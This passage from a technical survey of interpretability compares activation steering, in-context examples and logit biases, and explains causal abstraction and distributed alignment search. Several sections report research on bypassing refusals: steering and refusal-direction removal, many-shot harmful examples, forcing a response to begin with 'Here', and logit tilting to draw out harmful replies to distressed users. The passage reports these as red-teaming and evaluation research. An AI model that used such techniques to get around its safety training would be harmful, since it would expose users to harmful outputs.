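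### A formula for examples and steering

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, argue that examples and steering nevertheless change the same quantity. This quantity is the log-odds that the model assigns to a concept $c$, such as a particular persona, against its absence $c'$. By Bayes' rule, after a prompt $x$ these log-odds are

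$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)}=\log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')}+\log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}.$$

The first term on the right is the model's starting preference, which we can call $b$. The second is the evidence from the prompt. If every example fitted the persona and counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to the number of examples $N$. Earlier studies found that language models gain less from each additional example, so Bigelow and colleagues assume that example $n$ contributes $An^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 (here $\alpha$ is not a steering strength). The total is then approximately

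$$\int_0^N An^{-\alpha}\,dn=\frac{A}{1-\alpha}N^{1-\alpha}=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

For steering, they assume that the log-odds are a linear function of the activation $h$ and that its weights point along the concept's direction $d$. The log-odds then contain a term $k\,d\cdot h$ for some constant $k$. Adding $m$ times $d$ to the activation raises this term by $km\|d\|^2$, whatever the prompt is. With $a=k\|d\|^2$, the complete formula is

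$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)}=am+b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Setting this to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than not:

$$N^*=\left(-\frac{am+b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

For example, let $a=2$, $b=-6$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$. The formula then gives these probabilities of an answer that fits the persona.

| Examples | Without steering | Steering at $m=1$ |
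|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 11.9% |
| 16 | 11.9% | 50.0% |
| 36 | 50.0% | 88.1% |

Without steering, the model needs 36 examples to reach 50%, and with steering it needs 16. The vector always adds 2 to the log-odds, but this has the same effect as adding 4 examples when the prompt has none and 20 when it already has 16.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas, including psychopathy and moral nihilism. They asked models whether they would say a given statement. "Yes" matched the persona for half the statements and "No" for the other half, so a vector that only promoted "Yes" would have pushed half the answers away from the persona. For each model and persona, they fitted the four constants to average probabilities at 29 steering strengths and 25 example counts, from 0 to 128. They left out about three neighboring strengths at a time and predicted the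 probabilities at those strengths.

In Llama-3.1-8B, predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98, and predicted and actual values of $N^*$ correlated at 0.97. The correlations for probabilities were also 0.97 or higher in Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B. For traits the model already tended to express, the correlation was 0.87.

These results are good evidence that the two effects add on the log-odds scale, but only within a limited range. With very strong steering, the probability moved towards 50% however many examples the prompt contained. Steering had no clear effect on another model, Phi-4-mini. The fit also uses averages over 100 random sequences of examples, whereas the derivation implies that a vector shifts every input by the same amount. In other experiments, many inputs shift the wrong way, which conflicts with this stronger claim.

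The results also don't confirm Bigelow and colleagues' proposal that steering changes the model's starting preference and examples change the evidence. The prediction depends only on the sum, so the formula would fit equally well if $am$ were a kind of evidence.

### Activations that no prompt can produce

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, argue that steering and examples are not equivalent inside the model. A model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so only finitely many prompts exist, and each produces particular activations. Mishra and colleagues prove that a steered activation almost surely isn't one that any prompt produces.

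Let $\tilde r(\Theta)$ be a steered activation in a model with weights $\Theta$, and $r'(\Theta)$ the activation that some other prompt produces without steering. The two are equal if

$$g(\Theta)=\|r'(\Theta)-\tilde r(\Theta)\|^2=0.$$

If the network uses smooth functions such as GELU, a common choice in MLPs, then $g$ is real-analytic, meaning a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which $g$ is above zero, so it isn't zero everywhere. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore have zero probability of making the activations equal. Mishra and colleagues use an earlier result about gradient descent to extend this to trained models.

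The proof covers difference-of-means vectors built from at least two prompts of each kind. It assumes that the prompts differ in length and that no position has the same token in all prompts of one kind. Chat-formatted prompts usually break the second assumption because they start with the same marker. But that assumption is only needed to rule out special coincidences, so the conclusion probably still holds. Even if someone chooses a vector that makes one activation equal to a natural one, the next activation will almost surely differ.

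The theorem concerns exact equality, so it would also apply to a vector a million times shorter, which would hardly change the model's behavior. It therefore doesn't show that steered activations are far from natural ones, and the researchers leave the question of near matches open. The theorem also doesn't cover models that store numbers at reduced precision.

The experiments provide some evidence about how far steered activations are from those that prompts produce. They used an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every token at each position. In three small models, the algorithm worked on natural activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. The nearest match was usually the original prompt, which produces the unsteered answer.

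Llama-3.2-1B was also given up to 64 examples of a model complying with harmful requests. With 32 or more, it often complied, as it did when its refusal direction was removed. But as the number of examples increased, its activations moved further from those of the steered model. In another test, the model copied a steered answer word for word when told to, and its activations still didn't match the steered ones.

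### Why both results can hold

The log-odds in Bigelow and colleagues' formula are a single number, while an activation consists of thousands, so many different activations can give the same log-odds.

Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is the log-odds of complying, and the second reflects how many examples are in the prompt. The model starts at (−2, 0), and steering moves it to (0, 0). A few examples might move it to (−1, 3), and more examples to (0, 5). The log-odds approach the steered value of 0, but the distance from the steered activation grows from 2 to 3.2 to 5. Mishra and colleagues found this pattern. The growing distance doesn't show that the examples work through a different variable, because it may only reflect other information in the prompt.

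What follows depends on the grade of sameness.

Matching outputs are compatible with both results. Bigelow and colleagues found combinations of examples and steering that give nearly the same average probabilities, which can happen even when the activations differ.

Neither result shows whether the steering direction mediates the prompt's effect. Testing that requires an interchange intervention along that direction. The intervention could reproduce the whole shift without contradicting the theorem, because it matches only one direction. However, Bigelow and colleagues found that a vector computed from a single question became much less similar to one computed at the same layer once they added an example, so the relevant direction may change with the prompt.

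The formula supports an intervention match for changes in the number of examples and moderate changes in steering strength, at least on average. If the interventions also include copying whole activations between runs, the match can fail because the copied activations contain different information.

If the steps being compared are complete activations, the theorem rules out a match. If each step is a summary, such as the log-odds of a concept, the steps can still match, but only if later layers use that summary in the same way in both cases. We can state this requirement exactly using causal abstraction.

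### What a fixed logit bias can reproduce

A logit bias adds a fixed amount $\delta_y$ to the logit of each token $y$ and needs no access to activations. If we ignore normalization, it acts like a steering vector added after the last layer. If a logit bias reproduces a steering vector's effect, including on new inputs, the vector may do little more than favor certain words.

Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, show when a fixed bias is enough. They consider the best way to increase a reward, such as the number of correct answers, without moving too far from the original model. Let $Z(s,y)$ measure how good the outcomes are on average if the model chooses token $y$ after the text $s$ and then continues normally. The best correction to $y$'s logit is $\log Z(s,y)$, so one fixed bias is ideal if

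$$\log Z(s,y)=\delta_y+c(s),$$

where $c(s)$ is the same for all tokens and has no effect on the probabilities.

For example, if a phrase that introduces the final answer triples $Z$ in every context, adding $\log 3$, or about 1.1, to its logit is always right. But suppose "7" is four times as good as "8" in one problem and a quarter as good in another. The ideal change to the log-odds of "7" over "8" is +1.4 in the first problem and −1.4 in the second. These average to zero, so a fixed bias can't help with both.

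Cohen and colleagues trained a logit bias for Llama-3.1-8B on the model's own answers and their rewards. It raised accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 30.3% to 33.1%. On a harder science test, accuracy rose from 22.2% to 28.9%, which is only three more correct answers out of 45. The bias made mathematical symbols, digits, phrases that open a solution and the text that ends an answer more likely. It made the model less likely to repeat the question or explain at length. It couldn't select the right theorem or calculation, because that depends on the problem. Sinii and colleagues' last-layer vector for Qwen, which mainly promoted "To", seems closer to this bias than their middle-layer vectors are.

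Logit tilting avoids the main limitation by calculating a new bias at each step. Skapars and Manino (2026), in *BLOOM-WILT*, use it to look for rare harmful behaviors. They run the model a second time with a hidden instruction to show the behavior, and choose the next token from the scores

$$z_y=\log p(y\mid s)+\beta\log p(y\mid s,\text{instruction}).$$

If a token has a probability of 10% without the instruction and 80% with it, and there is only one alternative token, tilting at $\beta=1.5$ raises the probability from 10% to about 47%. The tests also included, for comparison, a static bias towards words that the model itself associated with the behavior.

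The table compares fixed biases with controls that can respond to the context. For answer length on MATH, the context-dependent control is LoRA, a small trained update to the model's weights. For a harmful response to distressed users, it is logit tilting of Qwen3.5-4B, and the scores are two judges' ratings of how strongly the behavior appeared.

| Measure | No control | Fixed bias | Context-dependent control |
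|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens, Llama-3.1-8B | 941 | 864 | 466 |
| Answer length in tokens, Qwen3-4B | 1,018 | 1,018 | 276 |
| Harmful behavior, main judge | 51.0% | 64.7% | 99.5% |
| Harmful behavior, second judge | 44.3% | 44.9% | 96.0% |

The fixed biases changed formatting and length somewhat, but were much less effective where the right word depended on the conversation. The second judge's scores showed almost no benefit from the fixed bias on the harmful behavior. In one example, the bias also made the model repeat the word "hollow".

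A match between tilting and a steering vector doesn't mean that the vector works only at the output. The model uses all its layers to calculate the second set of probabilities, so tilting is partly another form of prompting. Skapars and Manino also didn't test activation steering directly. Their closest comparison took the second set of probabilities from a copy of the model with its refusal direction removed from the weights, and it scored 58.8%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does use steering to find rare harmful outputs, but it then corrects for the difference between the steered and original probabilities, so the steered model doesn't need to work the same way as the original.

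Mishra and colleagues compare steering with a simple output-side control, forcing the response to begin with "Here". On 572 harmful requests, Llama-3-8B avoided the usual refusal phrases 3.8% of the time without intervention, 92.8% with "Here" and 99.0% with steering. In this model, steering could work mainly by changing how the response begins. In a version with additional safety training, steering must do more than change the first word, because "Here" had no effect while steering still succeeded 91.0% of the time.

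## Joining the two levels in one causal model

Suppose a prompt contains a few English words with their French translations, and a model then translates the next word into French. One researcher finds that the examples change the activations along a particular direction, and another finds that they make French words more likely. Causal abstraction can combine these findings into the single claim that the examples set a task variable, whose value is stored in one part of the activations and determines the probabilities of the next token. Researchers can test both explanations together by changing the value in the activations and checking whether the probabilities change as predicted.

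### High-level models and alignment maps

A high-level causal model consists of a few variables and the rules for calculating each one from those before it. Here a single variable $T$ stands between the input and the output:

$$T=t(\text{examples}),\qquad P(\text{next token})=f(T,w),$$

where $w$ is the word the model has to respond to. An alignment map connects this model to the network. It picks out the part of the activations that stands for $T$ and translates the numbers there into a value such as "French".

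The test is an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces the part of its activations that stands for $T$ with the value that part has on another input, the source. The researcher then makes the same swap in the high-level model and compares the two outputs.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the exact condition. Let $N$ be the network, $H$ the high-level model and $\tau$ the translation from the network's states to the model's. Then $H$ is an abstraction of $N$ if, for every input $x$ and every intervention that sets part of the network $I$ to a value $i$,

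$$\tau\big(N_{I\leftarrow i}(x)\big)=H_{\tau(I\leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big).$$

In other words, intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the high-level model. Since nobody can try every intervention, researchers usually test a set $D$ of base and source inputs, $b$ and $s$, and report the interchange-intervention accuracy:

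$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{output of }N\text{ after the swap}=\text{output of }H\text{ after the swap}\big].$$

A low score can mean that the high-level model is wrong, but it can also mean that the researcher looked in the wrong place. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that decides whether two inputs are both true (1) or not (0). It calculates

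$$h_1=0.94x_1-0.34x_2,\qquad h_2=0.34x_1+0.94x_2,$$

and outputs "true" if $h_1+h_2$ is above 1.8. This gives the right answer for all four inputs.

The obvious alignment matches $h_1$ to the first input and $h_2$ to the second. To test it, a researcher can use (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and swap the first variable. In the high-level model both variables are now true, so the output should be "true". In the network, $h_1$ becomes 0.60 and $h_2$ stays at 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, so the network outputs "false" and the alignment fails. But rotating the two activations by 20 degrees recovers $x_1$ and $x_2$ exactly. If the researcher swaps the first rotated coordinate and rotates back, the activations are 0.60 and 1.28, and the network outputs "true".

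### Distributed alignment search

In a language model, nobody knows the right rotation beforehand. Geiger and colleagues therefore introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds it by gradient descent:

1. Choose a high-level model, a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions $k$ for the variable.
2. Start with a matrix $R$ whose $k$ columns are perpendicular directions of length one in the activations.
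3. Run the network on a base and a source input, and record the activations $h_b$ and $h_s$.
4. Replace the base's values in the subspace with the source's, and let the network finish from the new activation $h'=h_b+R\,(R^\top h_s-R^\top h_b)$.
5. Work out the high-level model's answer after the same swap, and calculate the cross-entropy between that answer and the network's output.
6. Adjust $R$ to reduce the cross-entropy, leaving the network's weights alone, and repeat with many other pairs.
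7. Measure the interchange-intervention accuracy on new pairs.

*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents a version called Boundless DAS, which also learns how many dimensions the variable needs.

Because the training labels come from the high-level model, DAS searches for the subspace that best fits the hypothesis. Even a perfect score on new pairs can be misleading. Geiger and colleagues trained a network to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word. DAS found a subspace with 100% accuracy for the relation between the two words, such as that every dog is a mammal. But this subspace split into two parts that represented the words separately, so it encoded the information needed to work out the relation, not the relation itself. In their network for judging whether two pairs of symbols are alike, the subspaces for the two comparisons didn't split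 in this way.

A high-level model can also score well because it specifies very little. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers. Up to layer 4, DAS could find each number separately, and by layer 11 it could find only the total. Yet a high-level model with the total as its only variable scored 100% at every layer, including those where the network had not yet added any of the numbers. The 256-dimensional subspace could hold everything about the input that affected the answer, so swapping it always produced the source input's answer.

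The claim that "something in the activations determines the next token" would likewise pass every test without showing that the activations represent a task.

### One variable and eight swaps

A stronger claim must predict answers that the model would not give to either the base or the source prompt. Suppose the worked examples in each prompt show either opposites or French translations, and the word after them is "hot" or "big".

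Let the activation at the last token have two entries. The task lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8), with +1 for opposites and −1 for French. The word lies along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6), with +1 for "hot" and −1 for "big". The activation for "opposite of hot" is (1.4, 0.2), and for "French for big" it is (−1.4, −0.2).

With "opposite of hot" as the base and "French for big" as the source, the swap changes the task value from +1 to −1:

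$$h'=(1.4,\,0.2)-2\,(0.6,\,0.8)=(0.2,\,-1.4).$$

This is the activation for "French for hot", so the network should output "chaud". An output of "grand" would mean the subspace carried over the source's answer instead of its task.

Subspaces in real networks are less tidy. Suppose a researcher finds one with DAS and gets these results:

| Base | Source | Predicted answer | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
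| Opposite of "hot" | French for "big" | "chaud" | "chaud" |
| French for "hot" | Opposite of "big" | "cold" | "cold" |
| Opposite of "big" | French for "hot" | "grand" | "grand" |
| French for "big" | Opposite of "hot" | "small" | "grand" |
| Opposite of "hot" | Opposite of "big" | "cold" | "cold" |
| French for "hot" | French for "big" | "chaud" | "chaud" |
| Opposite of "big" | Opposite of "hot" | "small" | "small" |
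| French for "big" | French for "hot" | "grand" | "grand" |

The interchange-intervention accuracy is 7 out of 8, or 88%. But in half of the swaps the base and the source have the same task, so the answer shouldn't change. A subspace that the network ignored would get all of these right and score 50% overall. The researcher should also report the score for swaps that change the task, which is 3 out of 4. The same-task swaps are still useful, because a subspace that carried the word along with the task would fail them.

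The average also doesn't show which inputs cause the failures. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) instead looks for sets of inputs on which every swap works. By testing more words, the researcher might find that the high-level model holds for adjectives but fails for verbs.

If the swaps work, the two explanations have an intervention match for this set of swaps. The researcher can then check whether an existing function vector $v$ belongs to the same explanation by adding only its part inside the subspace, $RR^\top v$. If this part has the full effect of $v$ and the rest has none, the vector works by setting $T$. A step match needs more evidence. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) points out that interchange-intervention accuracy compares only outputs, so intermediate variables can disagree even when the score is perfect.

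### Scoring the top answer or the whole distribution

The table of swaps records only the network's most likely answer. This is the usual convention, but causal abstraction doesn't require it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines a general score with a measure of similarity that can be changed, and interchange-intervention accuracy is the special case that checks only whether the outputs are equal. An output-level explanation, however, describes changes in probabilities, most of which don't change the top answer.

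In the swap that should turn "cold" into "chaud", suppose that "cold" has a probability of 0.90 and "chaud" 0.05 when the examples show opposites, and the reverse when they show French. Two high-level models could describe the effect of the examples. In the single-route model, the examples affect the answer only through $T$, so the swap should produce the same probabilities as a real French prompt. In the two-route model, 60% of the examples' effect on the log-odds goes through $T$, and the rest takes a route that the swap doesn't change. The log-odds of "chaud" over "cold" should then rise from −2.9 to about +0.6, rather than to +2.9 as in the single-route model.

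| | "chaud" | "cold" | Other words | KL divergence of the network from the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network after the swap | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | |
| Single-route model | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Two-route model | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.0002 |

Both models predict "chaud", so they tie if only the top answer counts. The KL divergence clearly favors the two-route model, provided the researcher estimated the 60% from other words rather than from this result. The choice of model affects the verdict, because under the two-route model the activation-level explanation accounts for only part of the output shift.

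A score based on the whole distribution needs a predicted probability for every token, which a simple algorithm rarely provides. The single-route model instead uses the network's own probabilities on a natural prompt with the same task and word. DAS should be trained to match these probabilities too, because training only on the correct answer rewards making "chaud" as likely as possible, even beyond its natural probability. Training on whole distributions is feasible. *CAuSE* (2025), for instance, uses the KL divergence between two models' outputs after matching interventions as a training loss.

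The choice of score has already caused a disagreement over real results. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) studied how GPT-2 small completes unfinished sentences. One such sentence introduces Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. They used DAS to find a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to represent which name came first. Swapping activations along this direction removed an average of 46.7% of the log-odds in favor of the right name, but changed the top answer in only 4.2% of cases.

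Makelov and colleagues consider the effect substantial, because several components often contribute to the same signal and three like this one would reliably change the answer. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) interpret 4.2% as a failure to find anything. They note that reducing a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would also roughly halve the log-odds without visibly changing behavior.

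This is a good reason to report the log-odds as well as the percentage, but it doesn't apply to the disputed case. GPT-2 small typically favored the right name by about 33 to 1, and removing 46.7% of those log-odds would reduce the odds to about 6.5 to 1. Counting only top answers misses this change. Wu and colleagues are open to other measures, including KL divergence.

Measures that use probabilities can also disagree with one another. In the "chaud" example, the swap closes 59% of the log-odds gap to the French prompt but removes 82% of the KL divergence. A researcher should therefore choose the measure before the test, and rely on top answers alone only if the output-level explanation is about which answer the model gives.

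### Alignment maps that fit any network

Whatever the measure, a good score is only informative if a wrong high-level model would have scored worse. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that an unrestricted alignment map can match any algorithm to any network perfectly, provided that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- different inputs always produce different activations;
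- every layer has activations that can produce each output;
- the algorithm's steps fit the order of the layers;
- the network solves the task.

If every activation identifies its input, a flexible enough map can recover the input and compute the algorithm's variable from it. After a swap, the map can convert the new value into an activation that produces the required output. The map then implements the algorithm, and the network only has to be able to produce each answer.

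Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using invertible neural networks, on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, for the task with Mary and John. At every model size, the maps reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so in practice the problem also occurs in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

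One reply is to restrict the map in advance, usually to rotations. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance during training, and approached 100% only at the end. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe that the network represents the variable linearly. But they have no general argument for this restriction, and the linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself. This suggests that even a linear map can learn some of the task.

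Researchers therefore also need controls, such as running the same search on a network with random weights or testing the map on material that differs from its training data. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. For the task variable $T$, a comparable test would use words and worked examples that were not used to train DAS. Passing this test wouldn't show that $T$ is the only possible explanation, because Méloux and colleagues found that several algorithms can fit the same network.

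### Subspaces that use a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues showed that a single direction can mislead researchers as well. Their simplest example is a network that takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs

$$0\cdot h_1+2\cdot h_2+1\cdot h_3=x.$$

The network's output depends on $h_3$ but not on $h_1$, although $h_1$ varies with the input. Changing $h_2$ would affect the output, but $h_2$ is always zero, so this pathway is dormant.

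Suppose the base is 1 and the source is 5, and we swap along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is $2\cdot2+1=5$. The difference in $h_1$ has pushed $h_2$ away from zero and activated the dormant pathway, so the swap works perfectly even though this direction doesn't represent $x$.

They argue that the same thing happened in GPT-2 small's MLP layer. Swapping the layer's entire activation had no useful effect (−8%), but swapping along one direction inside it reduced the log-odds by 46.7%. This effect fell to 13.5% when they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero. Swapping along a direction in the residual stream reduced the log-odds by 140.7%, enough to reverse the typical answer, and removing the comparable part of that direction lowered the effect only to 127.5%.

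Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They apply the same test to $h_3$ in the small network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. The direction (0, 0, 1) is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which the output weights map to zero, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along only the second part moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5, so a direction that is clearly right would fail the test. They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later weights map to zero, and that an intervention using this variation is not suspicious.

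They also criticize an experiment on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Such a direction only has to return the source's answer, so its success is weak evidence of how the model recalls facts.

The objection to the test is sound, and Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the small network doesn't really distinguish between the directions. Rotating its hidden values gives the misleading direction the role of $h_3$. They reply that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix activations from separate components.

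The two groups mostly agree about the facts on GPT-2's MLP layer. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they changed the top answer in 4% of cases in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. They too conclude that the MLP carries hardly any information about the order of the names. Researchers can therefore check a result by swapping the whole component as well as the subspace. If swapping the subspace has a large effect and swapping the whole component has none, the effect depends on separating values that normally occur together.

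### Linking two unrelated directions

A direction can mislead even without a dormant pathway, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. They imagine a model that chooses between "is" and "are" by whether a noun is singular or plural. Its activations also record whether the noun is masculine or feminine, but this has no effect on the verb. Yet changing the activations from their value for "woman" to their value for "man" along a direction halfway between those for gender and number can change the verb, so the model wrongly appears to choose verbs by gender.

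The researchers found such features in two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using DAS with linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Restricting the map in advance therefore removes the worst problem but not this one.

A useful control is to search for a variable that the network almost certainly doesn't use. In the example with French and opposites, the rule in the high-level model could be that the network translates into French whenever the prompt contains an odd number of examples. If DAS finds a subspace that makes this rule score nearly as well as the real one, the score for $T$ is weak evidence.

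### Interventions that create unnatural activations

A swap combines values from two inputs, so it may create an activation that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, 2025) found that this happened with difference-of-means vectors, sparse autoencoders and DAS. They consider the divergence harmless if it doesn't affect later computation. It is misleading if it activates a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs, because the intervention can then produce the right answer in a way the network never does.

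Their example is a small network with three units. It assigns an input to class A if the units' total is positive, and a unit contributes only when its own input is above zero. Two activations belong to class A, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and two to class B, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The difference-of-means vector from B to A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The third unit responds to

$$h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4,$$

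which is never above zero for any of the four natural activations. Adding the vector to the first class-B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the sum is 0.5. The network now outputs A, but only because of this third unit. With the other class-B activation, the vector also produces A, this time through a unit that natural class-A inputs use. The same steering vector can therefore work in the normal way on one input and through an abnormal route on another.

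An unnatural activation can also have no visible effect in one context and change the answer in another. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the activations and testing it in different contexts. They also modified DAS so that activations after a swap stay close to natural ones with the same variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. But they acknowledge that smaller divergence doesn't rule out a hidden pathway, and that they have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

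In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) modified four language models, from GPT-2 small to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, by adding pathways that stayed inactive on every natural test prompt. They then switched these pathways off to see which successful interventions had depended on them. When distributed alignment search (DAS) could use the easily detectable kinds of pathway during training, 81 to 100% of its successes on a pronoun task relied mainly on them.

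Simple measures of distance from natural activations didn't identify successes through a hidden pathway. On the pronoun task, they scored only 0.21 to 0.46 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so these successes tended to look more natural than the others. Liu and Chen instead keep each later neuron within its range in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measure how much of the decision disappears. This method scored 0.82 or higher when a pathway pushed individual neurons out of their usual ranges, but between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models when only the combination of values was unusual.

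In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual ranges. In unmodified Qwen2.5, the figure was about 30% for one kind of search on subject-verb agreement, but Liu and Chen had deliberately kept that search out of the subspace most likely to carry the real signal. Ordinary swaps may therefore rarely rely on the kind of hidden pathway this test can detect. How often they rely on unusual combinations of normal values is unknown.

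## Checking how many other explanations fit equally well

More than one explanation can pass every test in a set of interventions. Different steering vectors can have the same effect, models with different representations can give nearly the same probabilities, and several algorithms can fit one network. So a researcher who finds that an activation-level explanation matches an output-level one also needs to know how many other activation-level explanations would have matched it. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if only one value of it fits the data.

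### Many vectors and one behavior

Suppose the log-odds of a formal greeting over a casual one equal $2h_1+h_2$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are two entries of an activation. Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises the log-odds by 2, and so does adding (0, 2), although the two vectors are perpendicular. Adding their difference, (1, −2), doesn't change the log-odds, so a researcher can add any multiple of it to either vector and get the same effect.

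For a small steering vector $v$, the change in all the logits is approximately $Jv$, where $J$ is the Jacobian that relates one layer's activations to the logits. The null space of $J$ consists of the vectors $v_0$ for which $Jv_0=0$, so

$$J(v+v_0)=Jv+Jv_0=Jv.$$

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) conclude in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that infinitely many vectors have the same effect whenever the null space contains a nonzero vector.

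How much this result matters in practice depends on the size of the null space. After the last layer there is hardly any, because a change in any direction normally alters some token's logit. For earlier layers, Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size from the activations themselves. Over 200 prompts, the activations of Llama-3.1-8B varied noticeably along only about 60 of 4,096 directions. But if each prompt contributed one activation, 200 prompts could have revealed at most 199 directions in any model. A direction along which activations rarely vary may also affect the output, as Makelov and colleagues' dormant pathway does. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they didn't check whether the unused directions lie in the Jacobian's null space. The Jacobian also changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector that has no effect on the output for one prompt may change it for another.

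They then tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. For each of five traits, such as formality and truthfulness, they built a difference-of-means vector from 50 pairs of prompts and added a random perpendicular direction to it. Classifiers scored how strongly the trait appeared in responses to 100 new prompts. They compared the scores for the original and altered vectors using Cohen's $d$, the gap between the two averages divided by the spread of individual scores, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. Over ten random directions, $d$ averaged about 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen.

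This is weak evidence that other directions would work equally well, because each altered vector still contained the whole original vector. The added direction also had a length of only one, which may be short compared with the steering vector. Some differences weren't negligible either. In a larger test with 50 random directions, the average $d$ was 0.24 to 0.29 for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama. In another test, it reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute the 0.7 to noisy classifiers, but noise widens the spread of scores, which should normally make $d$ smaller.

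They also compared each steering vector with the first principal component, the direction along which the activations varied most. The cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet $d$ never exceeded 0.26. This comparison leaves out the unsteered model, so two vectors that both had little effect would also look equivalent. That may have happened here. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so if the components had strong effects, some of the ten combinations of trait and model should have had the wrong sign and shown a large difference.

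The logits reveal differences that trait scores can miss. When the perpendicular direction was as long as the steering vector, adding it moved Qwen's logits 85 to 105% as far as steering had, and Llama's 54 to 84% as far. Replacing the steering vector with a random one of the same length moved the logits further still, but replacing a vector is a longer step than adding to it, by a factor of $\sqrt2$. That difference alone would make the shift from adding 0.71 times the shift from replacing, and for Qwen it was 0.67 to 0.73 times. Much of the apparent freedom to choose a different vector may therefore come from measuring a single trait instead of the whole distribution.

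Another experiment provides stronger evidence because it searched for alternatives instead of drawing them at random. It started with a vector at layer 8 of Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat that made the model answer in Python code. It then used gradient descent to find vectors that produced nearly the same activations at layer 16 as the original, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. More than 800 of them still made the model write code, in a residual stream with only 2,048 dimensions. For roughly the first 700, the KL divergence between the next-token distributions produced by the new and original vectors on the test prompt was close to zero.

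The new vectors were about 20 units long, while the original was 7, and the ones the experimenter shortened to 7 no longer worked. Each new vector may have a small component along a single effective direction $e$, which would explain this. If $n$ perpendicular vectors all have a cosine similarity of $c$ with $e$, then $nc^2\le1$, so for 800 vectors $c$ is at most 0.035. A vector of length 20 could then move the activation 0.7 units along $e$, as far as a vector of length 7 with a cosine similarity of 0.1.

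But this can't be the whole explanation. The average of 20 such vectors would push the activation just as far along $e$, but it made the model refuse the request instead of writing code. Averages worked again when the experimenter lengthened them. The layers in between must respond to these vectors in a more complicated way than the linear argument assumes.

### Many representations and one distribution

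Two models can also give exactly the same probabilities from different final activations. If the activations and the unembedding rows use all the available dimensions, the two models' final activations can differ only by an invertible linear map, so every probe on one model's final activations has an exact counterpart in the other.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that this guarantee doesn't survive small differences in the probabilities, if KL divergence is the measure. For every $\epsilon>0$, there are two models $p$ and $p'$ with

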